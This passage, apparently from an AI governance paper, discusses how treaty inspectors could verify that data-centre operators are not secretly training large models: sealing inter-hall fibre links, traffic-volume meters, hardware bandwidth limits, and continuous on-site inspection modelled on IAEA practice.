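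Inspectors could have the operator unplug the fibres between the halls, then seal the ports and the cable route, so that rejoining the halls means breaking a seal. This is cheap and reveals little to inspectors, but it works only if the operator has no legitimate need for a fast link. If the operator does need one, inspectors need either a device on the link that records how much data passes or a hardware limit such as the one Scher and Thiergart propose for pods. Recording only the volume is less intrusive than copying the data, but heavy traffic does not necessarily mean training, so inspectors would have to ask the operator about it.

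The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids most of the timing problem by giving inspectors ongoing physical access at first. The IAEA uses continuous inspection at some plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, though an inspector doesn't always have to be present at every moment. An inspector who lives near the data center could reach the hall within minutes, but would still need the switch records to know how the machines were connected the night before.
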